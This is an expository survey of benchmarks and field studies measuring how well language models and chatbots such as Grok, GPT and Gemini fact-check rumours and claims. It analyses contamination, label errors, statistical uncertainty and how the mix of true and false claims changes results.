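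Comparing old claims with new ones gives a rougher measure. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 and 49% of later ones. Some of that drop may be because the later claims are harder.

None of these studies used PHEME or VitaminC. VitaminC's contrastive pairs limit how much memory can help a model, but PHEMEPlus has no such protection. The models in RECV still got about a fifth of the deductive PHEMEPlus rumours wrong. If contamination raised their scores, they read the evidence even less accurately than the results suggest.

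### What 36 rumours can show

In three of RECV's 15 runs on PHEMEPlus, the models got 38.89% of the abductive rumours wrong. The two decimal places suggest precision, but there were only 36 such rumours, so the figure means 14 mistakes. A confidence interval shows which underlying error rates are compatible with a result like this. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of items n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

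(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For an error rate of 14/36, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.442 ± 0.168) ÷ 1.107, or about 25% to 55%. That range includes 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes independent items and many PHEME rumours belong to the same story. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take some 370 independent rumours.

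Comparisons between runs have the same problem. When GPT-4 had to give a reason before its label, its mistakes on these rumours rose from 14 to 19, which Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues call the worst case of a notable drop in performance. If giving a reason made no real difference, each rumour that only one run got right would be equally likely to favour either run. The evidence of a drop would be strongest if there were exactly five such rumours, all favouring the run without reasons. Even then, the probability of all five favouring the same run by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20. If there were more such rumours, some would have to favour the other run, which would weaken the evidence.

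The VitaminC figures are even less precise. RECV lists 29 abductive claims from VitaminC, but error rates such as 23.33% and 36.67% are possible only with 30, so one claim seems to have changed category between the two tables. The finding that the models did worse on abductive claims is more reliable, because it holds in every run on all three datasets.

Niwa and colleagues handled the problem of related items better. To estimate the uncertainty in their scores, they repeatedly drew random sets of whole questions, which kept all the claims from one question together. This way, they found no significant difference in overall accuracy among their four best models. Researchers could do the same with PHEME by drawing whole stories.

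### When the label may be wrong

A model can also lose points for a good answer. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues use a VitaminC item to illustrate how models rely on part of the evidence and ignore the rest. The claim is that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia. The evidence describes the university as a major Chinese research university in Beijing and a member of the C9 League of Chinese universities. The gold label is "refuted". All the models answered "supported", reasoning that China is a sovereign state, and the researchers count this as an error in which the models ignored the claim.

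The models' answer looks better than the label. Beijing is in China, and China is a unitary state in East Asia, so the claim is true, and nothing in the sentence contradicts it. A strict reader could object that the sentence does not specify what kind of state China is, so the correct label is "not enough information". In that case both the models' answer and "refuted" would be wrong, but RECV did not offer that label.

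RECV is also inconsistent about background knowledge. It accepts evidence about Neptune's seasons as support for a claim about Pluto, which requires a much larger step than knowing that China is a country in East Asia.

RECV's labellers probably missed this because they took the gold label as given and only classified the reasoning behind it. Their agreement scores therefore don't show whether the gold labels were right. A single doubtful item changes a score on 500 claims by only 0.2 points, but this one counted against every model, and the researchers used it to explain how models fail.

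Other VitaminC labels are wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had experts review items where language models' predictions strongly conflicted with the original label. In one item, the evidence said that the British government and the National Health Service had set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The claim paraphrased this, but the original label marked it as inconsistent with the evidence. A model gave a 0.99 probability that the claim was consistent, and the experts also judged it consistent.

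*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar method but also allows for items with no clear answer. When a model's verdict differs from the label, annotators read the model's reasoning and decide whether the model is wrong, the label is wrong, or the case is debatable. The researchers then put the clear items, with corrected labels, in one dataset and the ambiguous ones in another. The Peking University item would probably be judged mislabelled or debatable.

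Audits that recheck labels only where a model disagrees with them miss the items where the model and the label are wrong in the same way. They are therefore much more likely to find wrong labels that lowered a model's score than wrong labels that raised it, so the corrections can inflate the models' scores.

### What the tests leave out

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues excluded unverified claims from RECV because they believed such claims always involve deduction, as the evidence is missing or contradictory. That is reasonable for comparing kinds of reasoning, but it makes the score a poor guide to how a model would handle circulating rumours, which may still be unverified.

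A rough calculation shows how much leaving out unverified rumours can raise a score. Of the 1,972 rumours in PHEMEPlus, 571 (29%) are unverified. The best RECV run on PHEMEPlus got about 80% of its 500 rumours right. If that model kept the same accuracy on the true and false rumours but had to answer "supports" or "refutes" every time, it would get every unverified rumour wrong, and its accuracy on the full set would be about 57% (0.71 × 0.80).

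RECV, VitaminC and PHEMEPlus also give the model the evidence. Niwa and colleagues came closer to a real search by testing with extracts from ten pages, but they made sure that one extract contained the passage the annotators had used. A person checking a new rumour has no such guarantee. On the morning of the Ottawa shooting, for example, a search for the Rideau Centre could have returned the police's own mistaken report.

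### CommunityFact: labels from users' corrections

One way to address contamination is to keep replacing old items with claims newer than the models' training data. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) builds such a benchmark from Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X. It uses notes on politics and finance, written in 2025 in five languages, that raters had judged helpful, and excludes those about images and video.

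OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then turned each post and its note into claims that make sense on their own. A claim is labelled "false" if it repeats something in the post that the note refutes, and "true" if the note supports or clarifies it. This produced 15,992 claims, 9,970 of them labelled "true". Anyone can run the same program on newer notes to produce a new version. For testing, the researchers held back the most recent claims in each language and subject, 3,578 in total.

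The table shows macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for three models that can search the web.

| Model | Claim and date only | With written reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Answering "true" to every one of these claims would score 38.6, so GPT-5-nano's first result is no better than a fixed answer. Search raised the scores of all three models, while reasoning without evidence raised two and slightly lowered the third. Scores also varied by language and subject. Even with search, GPT-5-nano scored 83.6 on Japanese finance and 59.5 on French finance.

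When the researchers checked a sample of the note-based labels, they agreed with 90.3% of them. A model that always agreed with the human judges would therefore match only about nine labels in ten, so the labels may account for part of the gap between Grok-4.3 and a perfect score. Some mismatches arose because GPT-5.5 had slightly changed the claim, for instance from "the highest" to "among the highest". Others involved questions on which a fair judge can disagree with a note, such as the status of Kashmir, or notes that addressed a claim's context without settling the claim.

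X shows a note only when raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful, so rumours on which raters stay divided never enter the benchmark. The remaining claims are probably easier to settle than a typical political rumour.

Scores from tests with web search are harder to interpret because the researchers ran them months after the posts appeared, when a search could often find corrections that other people had published. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that once a helpful note exists, much of the checking is already done. Their search scores are therefore better evidence of how well a model finds an existing correction than of how it would have judged the post when it first appeared.

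### VeriTaS: labels from professional fact-checks

Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) use labels from professionals in *VERITAS*. Their benchmark has 25,000 claims, 1,000 for each quarter from early 2020 to early 2026, and they plan to add a new set every quarter until at least the end of 2028. The claims come from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, and many include images or video.

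Fact-checkers use many different rating scales, from "half true" to "three Pinocchios". To make them comparable, four language models read each fact-checking article and score the claim from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the claim is acceptable as presented ("intact"). A score near −1 means that it is "compromised", for example because it is false, leaves out important context or uses a picture from another event. Zero means that there isn't enough information. The program averages the four scores and discards claims on which the models disagree strongly. In a check on 204 claims, people who followed the same procedure reached the same broad category as the models in 97.5% of cases. This shows that the models translate the fact-checkers' ratings faithfully, but not that those ratings are right.

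The main measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a model's score and the label. A completely reversed verdict has a squared error of 2², or 4, and answering 0 every time gives a mean of about 1. The table shows results for the first quarter of 2026, which is later than the training data of every model tested.

| Model | Error without search | Error with search | With search, intact claims | With search, compromised claims |
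|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 1.362 | 0.333 |

Even the best result, 0.183, is equivalent to reversing about one verdict in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. The last two columns show that three of the four models made larger errors on intact claims than on compromised ones, with GPT-5.2's more than three times as large. These models therefore err towards wrongly refuting claims, as GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did on real claims containing numbers.

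VeriTaS also provides the clearest measurement of contamination. Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search and compared results on claims from before and after each model's training cutoff. The average error rose from about 0.6 before the cutoff to more than 0.8 after it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. Text-only claims showed the same pattern, so the growing share of videos does not explain it. The researchers conclude that only the latest quarter is generally suitable for testing, so every VeriTaS score goes out of date as new models appear.

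A recently published claim is not necessarily new to a model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) had six models write fact-checking articles and measured how closely these resembled the professionals' versions. Some claims that fact-checkers published after the models' training ended still produced very similar articles, because the claims concerned historical events or established policies already covered in the models' training. Such knowledge is useful in practice, since real rumours also recycle old stories, but it means that a good score on recent claims does not prove that a model can find and read new evidence.

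The true claims in VeriTaS are less natural than the false ones. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims they suspect, and only about 0.3% of their reviews yield an intact claim. To balance the benchmark, language models rewrote compromised claims into correct ones, which make up roughly half of the total. Their wording could reveal the verdict, as phrases like "did not" could in FEVER. When tested, two models did not consistently do better on the rewritten claims, but the comparison included only 147 original intact claims.

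Neither of the two new benchmarks tests models on unresolved rumours. CommunityFact has only "true" and "false" labels. VeriTaS allows a score of 0, but each quarter consists of 500 intact and 500 compromised claims, so abstaining is never the right answer. Both benchmarks include only claims that volunteers or professionals have already settled.

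## Comparisons with professional fact-checkers' verdicts

Fact-checking organisations have published verdicts on many thousands of claims, which researchers can use as gold labels. The claims come from speeches, interviews and social media posts, and the model usually has to find its own evidence or select it from a large collection. These tests are therefore closer to real use than VitaminC or RECV. A model's verdict can match a professional's and still be wrong, because fact-checkers make mistakes and sometimes disagree with one another.

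### PolitiFact's six grades

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, collected 24,611 claims from 2007 to October 2024 that had been rated by PolitiFact, an American organisation that checks statements by politicians and claims that spread online. PolitiFact uses six grades: "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire", the last for claims that are false and ridiculous. The researchers tested samples of the claims on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model had to choose one of the six grades or "not enough information". The main results cover the 6,137 claims on which every model returned a usable answer.

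At first the models were given only the claim and the name of whoever had made it. Some could search the web, but most had to rely on what they had learned in training. Some were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. The researchers then ran every model again with summaries of PolitiFact articles. A program searched a database of 24,451 summaries and added the closest matches, usually six, to the prompt.

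The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models. All 15 date from March 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Claim and speaker only | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 |
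| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

The score of 0.26 cannot be compared with the 0.76 that Claude 3 Sonnet reached on PHEMEPlus in the RECV tests, because RECV offered two labels and PolitiFact uses six. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims "false", more than any other grade, yet answering "false" every time would score 0.08. If the researchers had merged the top three grades into "true" and the bottom three into "false", the same answer would have scored 0.37. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) gives similar figures for another set of fact-checked claims, where always choosing the most common label scores 0.39 with two labels and 0.10 with five.

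The grades are also hard to tell apart. In the prompt, "mostly true" meant that a claim was accurate but needed clarification, and "half true" meant that it left out important details or took things out of context. A model may know the facts and still choose the neighbouring grade. Macro-F1 counts that error the same as rating a "pants on fire" claim true, so the low scores don't show how far off the models were.

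The models did badly without evidence. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's grade for 27% of the claims, while answering "false" every time would have matched 31%. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, called roughly 70% of the claims "mostly false". The main reason is probably that the models lacked information. For example, a model needs to know estimates for the 2013 and 2018 government shutdowns to grade the claim that each cost the American economy billions of dollars. PolitiFact's articles are public and many are years old, so the training data probably included some of them, but the models could not reliably recall the verdicts. Reasoning cannot supply a missing figure, and it raised scores by only 0.06 on average.

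### Finding a verdict that someone has already published

Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76, but in 46% of its answers the model linked to the PolitiFact article whose verdict it had to predict. As with CommunityFact, the score therefore partly measures how well a model finds a published verdict. Quelle and Bovet avoided this in an earlier study, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), by removing PolitiFact's pages from the search results. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 claims, 500 for each grade. DeVerna and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as low, ranging from 0% to 86%, even with search.

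Google's models gained nothing from search. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and its score fell slightly. A chatbot's search feature can work very differently depending on what the model looks up and whether it uses what it finds.

Models scored highest with the curated summaries, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The right summary was among the six in 98% of cases, so a model usually only had to recognise it and copy the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their test can't establish that, because a model could copy the verdict without reasoning from the evidence. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have tested their conclusion.

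The result is still useful for claims that somebody has already checked, since false stories often return. A system that matches a post to an old fact-check can be very accurate if the fact-check is right and the match is good. When the right summary was missing, the models should have answered "not enough information", but they often gave a grade anyway. The best set-up, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, scored 0.92. Most of its errors were confusions between "false" and "pants on fire", which would mislead few readers. It gave a different answer to 36% of the "pants on fire" claims, probably "false" in most cases.

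Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center says in *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* that the summaries improved accuracy by 233 percent. That figure is the average relative increase in macro-F1, and it is large because the starting scores were low.

DeVerna and colleagues also looked at which sites the search models cited. Nearly all the sites had high reliability ratings, and on average they leaned left. The measure of political leaning is based on who shared each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, so it describes a site's audience, not the accuracy or slant of its articles. The leftward lean could still affect whether conservative readers trust the verdicts.

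### AVeriTeC and its yearly contests

*AVeriTeC* has rules meant to keep published verdicts out of the evidence. Annotators took each claim from an article by one of 50 fact-checking organisations, wrote questions about the claim and answered them from web pages. They could not cite the article itself, and their search tool showed only pages published before the claim. About 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset still come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

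A different annotator then read only the questions and answers and chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if they also disagreed, the claim was dropped. The gold label is therefore the annotators' reading of the evidence, which can differ from the fact-checker's. When other annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, they reached a kappa of 0.619. With four labels and chance agreement calculated as random choice, this means the verdicts matched on about 71 claims.

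Accuracy figures on AVeriTeC need to be compared with the 71% agreement between two groups of annotators and with the share of refuted claims. *ClaimCheck* reports that HerO, a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, matched 75.2% of the gold labels on a set of 500 claims, which is close to the agreement between annotators. Refuted claims make up 61% of that set, so answering "refuted" every time would have beaten the 53.2% that GPT-4o reached on it without evidence.

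The AVeriTeC contests use a stricter score, which credits a system for a claim only if its verdict is right and it has found enough of the annotators' evidence. One claim in the dataset is that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators' evidence gives total emissions for 2007, a lower total for 2017, and a rise of about 3.4% in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The dataset labels this claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A system that found only the first two figures would have two thirds of the evidence, if each figure counts as one piece, and would probably call the claim supported.

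The winning score in the AVeriTeC contest fell between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the contest changed. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a winning score of 63% among 21 teams, most of which relied on large commercial models. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning score of 33.17%. In 2025 the organisers allowed only openly available models that fit on one graphics processor and take no more than a minute per claim on average, to encourage systems that fact-checkers can afford.

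They also wrote a new test of 1,000 claims from 2024 and changed how they scored the evidence. The old method compared words, and its scores agreed poorly with human judgement. For example, if two systems check how much South Africans drink, one might find the country's rank in Africa and the other the average litres per person. Both facts are useful, but they share few words. The new method uses a language model to split the annotators' evidence into single facts and count how many of them the system's evidence supports. With so many changes, the fall from 63% to 33% does not show that systems got worse.

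*The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, which covers claims that combine text with a picture. All six teams in the final test beat the organisers' baseline, and the winner scored 0.5455. This is again a different task, and a contest score cannot show whether a system failed on the verdict or on the evidence.

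### Scoring each stage separately

In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures. Their benchmark, FactArena, tests 16 models in three stages. A model first splits a complex claim into sub-claims. It then receives the title and short extract of the top Google result for the whole claim, and summarises the useful facts. Finally, it gives a verdict with a justification.

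A verdict can be compared with a gold label, but a split or a summary has no single right answer. FactArena therefore shows the work of two models to a panel of other language models, which choose the better one. Judges may not rate their own work. For the first stage, the judges build a shared guideline out of the models' various splits, and for the second they use Wikipedia as a reference. Many such contests produce a rating R for each model, on the system that chess players use, in which the chance that model a beats model b is

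1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. These ratings depend on the order of the contests, so Lin and colleagues also used a method based on all the results together.

They found large differences between a model's accuracy on verdicts and its skill in the whole process. A model that does well when a tester supplies the evidence may therefore be a poor choice for checking a rumour from start to finish, as Niwa and colleagues' tests with several pages also suggested. The ratings only compare the models with each other, so the best of the 16 may still make many mistakes. The panel of language models that judged them may also share their habits, although Lin and colleagues report that its choices closely matched those of human experts. The evidence stage also relies on a single search extract, which few journalists would consider enough to check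 a claim.

### Full Fact's tests on current questions

Most PolitiFact and AVeriTeC claims were old by the time researchers tested models on them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks chatbots about subjects that are still current. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

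Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions, such as those on voter ID and asylum support. But some chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as current, and several presented a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it covered all four nations. In a few cases, a model gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question.

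Repeating the questions daily can reveal changes in a model's answers that a benchmark asking each question once would miss. A person who asks only once has no way to know which of those answers they got. However, twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, and many of them concern public rules and figures rather than rumours.

Full Fact (2026) published a separate analysis on 28 August that is closer to rumour checking. Its staff asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and claims about wars and royal family quarrels. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claim. The earlier answers matter most, because the models could not yet have found Full Fact's article. The later errors show that publishing a correction does not guarantee that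 a chatbot will use it. Full Fact chose items it already thought worth checking, so the analysis does not show how chatbots handle everyday questions.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of how six commercial chatbots handled emerging news. Accuracy differed substantially between regions, and the chatbots did much worse when the question was flawed.

### State propaganda and the AI summary

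The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

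In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. They also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them place above the links. NPR judged whether each answer challenged the story at the start, analysed it correctly somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled.

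The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. The AI summaries did worse overall but still debunked a majority. Google's summaries mostly succeeded, Microsoft Bing's mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

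NPR counted only complete failures when it compared chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. This rule favours search engines, because a page with one good link passes even if a reader clicks on a bad one. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries failed more often.

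A single label can hide problems in a muddled answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a fake video in the magazine's name. Meta AI did warn that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end, so a reader who stopped early might have believed the story.

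With thirty questions, the test gives only a rough score for any one chatbot. If a chatbot debunks 75% of them, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 57% to 87%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the questions come in pairs. All the questions were in English. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing summaries for the failed questions after NPR reported them to the company, so nobody can now repeat that part of the test. The change may not help with other false stories.

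The test's main weakness is that all 15 narratives were false. A chatbot that rejected any surprising story about a war would have scored 100%, so the test can't detect when a chatbot wrongly rejects a true story, as several recent models tend to do. Adding 15 true but surprising stories would have shown whether the chatbots weighed the evidence or rejected surprising stories by default.

NewsGuard's other tests have the same limit. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, while seven Chinese ones failed 53% of the time. The gap came mainly from Chinese chatbots declining to answer, which counts as a failure to debunk even though it spreads nothing false. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) found that ten leading tools repeated false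 claims 35% of the time. The questions and scoring rules differ from NPR's, so comparing the two results can't show whether chatbots have improved.

In NPR's data, state-aligned sites appeared more often among the sources of Claude's failed answers than among those of its successful ones. Those sites may have misled the model, or there may have been few other sources to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is often the case when a rumour starts.

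### The claims that fact-checkers choose

One objection to tests built on fact-checks is that the claims are not typical, because fact-checkers mostly examine claims they already suspect. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test, 71.9% of the claims are refuted and 22.2% supported. PolitiFact rated only 639 of DeVerna's 6,137 claims plainly "true".

This matters because a model that is reliable on one mix of claims can be unreliable on another. GPT-5.4 Pro correctly judged 95% of the false claims and 78% of the true ones among Aarnes and Setty's numerical claims. The table applies these rates to 1,000 claims, first with roughly the share of false claims in AVeriTeC's 2025 test and then with one false claim in ten. For simplicity, it counts every other claim as true.

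| | 72% of claims false | 10% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims correctly refuted | 684 of 720 | 95 of 100 |
| True claims wrongly refuted | 62 of 280 | 198 of 900 |
| Share of all refutations that are right | 92% | 32% |

A reader can nearly always trust the model's refutations with the fact-checkers' mix of true and false claims, but two out of three of the same model's refutations are wrong with the other mix. The calculation probably overstates the share of wrong refutations, because the true claims that fact-checkers examine tend to look doubtful, and a model may make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones.

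The objection is also weaker for rumours than for claims in general. People who ask a chatbot about a post usually have some reason to doubt it, so the posts they ask about may be closer to a fact-checker's selection than to a random sample. Knowing how close would require counting how many of those posts turn out to be true.

Selection also affects the share of unresolved claims. Only 4.2% of the claims in AVeriTeC's 2025 test are labelled "not enough evidence", whereas 29% of PHEME's rumours are unverified. Fact-checkers probably publish less often on stories they cannot settle, and AVeriTeC's annotators discarded claims on which they kept disagreeing. A model that always gives a firm verdict therefore loses little on the AVeriTeC test.

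## Observations of AI fact-checking on X

People on X ask chatbots about rumours that are still spreading. A user replies to a post, tags Grok, the chatbot that X offers its users, and asks something like "is this true?". Grok's answer appears publicly under the question. X also lets outside programs write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under some posts. Grok's answers and the notes are public, so researchers can study the verdicts people receive on claims they chose themselves. But almost none of these posts has a gold label, so researchers mostly have to compare the verdicts with other opinions.

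### Counting the requests

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that an early version of the study found 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to check another post between March and September 2025, and almost 1.4 million requests to the two bots once the researchers included other ways of asking. The February 2026 version reports 1,671,841 requests from February to September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. According to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, a September 2026 version reports 1,555,275.

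The total depends on what counts as a request. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) drew a random sample of 169,137 posts in all languages that invoked Grok between March and May 2025, its first months on X. A language model sorted the posts by purpose and classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something, more than twice the other study's share. Its labels matched those of two people only fairly well on 500 of the posts. Some requests are jokes at a poster's expense. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", and a model classed about a quarter of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

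### Who asks, and who sees the answer

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of Grok users sent a single prompt and 1.46% sent five or more. Repeat users asked for verification less often than the others and used Grok more to argue. About half of the prompts were in English. Renault and colleagues studied English-language fact-checking requests and found that Grok's users were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity's users. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have done in earlier studies.

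The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts, so a typical wrong verdict misleads few people. However, a rare reply under a viral post can reach a large audience.

Grok answered in a median of 2.68 minutes in spring 2025, and Wack and Warren measured 59 seconds in early 2026. But the median request for verification came about six hours after the post it concerned. If rumours on X take about as long to settle as those in the early PHEME sample, many people ask after reporters have confirmed the true stories but before they have disproved the false ones.

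### How often the verdicts agree

Users asked both Grok and Perplexity to check some posts. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of these posts, and on 13.6% one bot called the post true and the other called it false. They differed less sharply on the remaining third. Both bots therefore called at most 66.2% of the posts (52.6 + 13.6) simply true or false, and they contradicted each other on at least one in five of those. In each contradiction, at least one bot was wrong, unless they had assessed different claims in the same post.

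Renault and colleagues also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The gap between bots and people was statistically significant, but it is smaller in the paper's September 2026 version, which uses 188 posts and three fact-checkers. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

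Grok agreed with individual fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (59.3%), but the best possible score for a bot is about 15 points or more above Grok's. If the three fact-checkers never gave three different ratings, they must have been unanimous on about 39% of the posts and split two to one on the other 61%. A bot that always gave the majority rating would then agree with an individual fact-checker on 39% + ⅔ × 61%, or about 80% of occasions. If every disagreement was instead a three-way split, the best possible score would be about 73%.

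The low agreement among the professionals also limits what such comparisons can show. Many posts mix facts with opinion or leave out context, so careful people can reasonably rate them differently. Some disagreements between Grok and a fact-checker will be of this kind and others will be plain mistakes by Grok, but the agreement rate does not distinguish between them.

### Why Grok on X can differ from Grok in a test

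Renault and colleagues also tested Grok through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send text directly to a model. The API versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Several differences between the API and the bot could explain the gap.

- **Instructions.** The company writes the hidden instructions that the bot on X follows, and Bobek and colleagues describe its manner there as deliberately humorous. Through the API, the researcher writes the prompt and can ask for one rating from a fixed list.
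- **Context.** A user on X may write only three words, so the bot has to work out which claim in the post is in doubt. It may also take other people's replies as evidence, as some open models did with surrounding text in the Japanese tests by Niwa and colleagues.
- **Time.** The bot answers on the day. Researchers usually send their questions later, when a search may find corrections that did not exist before.
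- **Effort and version.** A public bot has to answer millions of people quickly, and its owner can change the model behind it at any time. A researcher can choose a version and let it search or reason for longer.
- **Measurement.** The bot writes prose, which somebody has to turn into a rating. When two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined for Wack and Warren, they agreed on 84%. Errors at this step lower the bot's measured agreement even when its answer was good.

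Most laboratory studies test models through an API, so their scores may be higher than the accuracy people on X get from the same model.

### The posts that people doubt

Wack and Warren estimate what share of the posts that ordinary users ask about are true. In their main sample of 29,294 posts, Grok gave a firm verdict on 19,042 and called 51.4% of those true. By comparison, about 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 professional fact-checking organisations are "true".

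A refutation is less reliable when fewer of the claims checked are false. If half of 1,000 claims on X are false, a model with GPT-5.4 Pro's error rates on numerical claims would refute 475 false claims and 110 true ones. About 81% of its refutations would be right, compared with 92% for the fact-checkers' mix of claims.

The 51.4% figure is weak because it relies on Grok's own verdicts. Wack and Warren checked a sample with a Perplexity model that searches the web. Where it could reach a judgement, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Treating Perplexity as correct gives almost the same share of true claims, 50.2%, so Grok's errors in the two directions may roughly cancel out. However, both bots can make the same mistake when they find the same misleading source.

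The sample is also selective in ways that the researchers cannot correct. It contains only posts that somebody doubted or wanted to mock, and then tagged with one of a few English phrases, so it misses false posts that everybody believes. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts in the original collection had disappeared, and false posts may be more likely to disappear.

Of the 24,439 posts with an answer from Grok, it called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. A mixed answer did not always mean the facts were unsettled, as Perplexity judged 100 of 167 such posts accurate. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often could not check them. Most of the others mentioned unnamed reports or searches.

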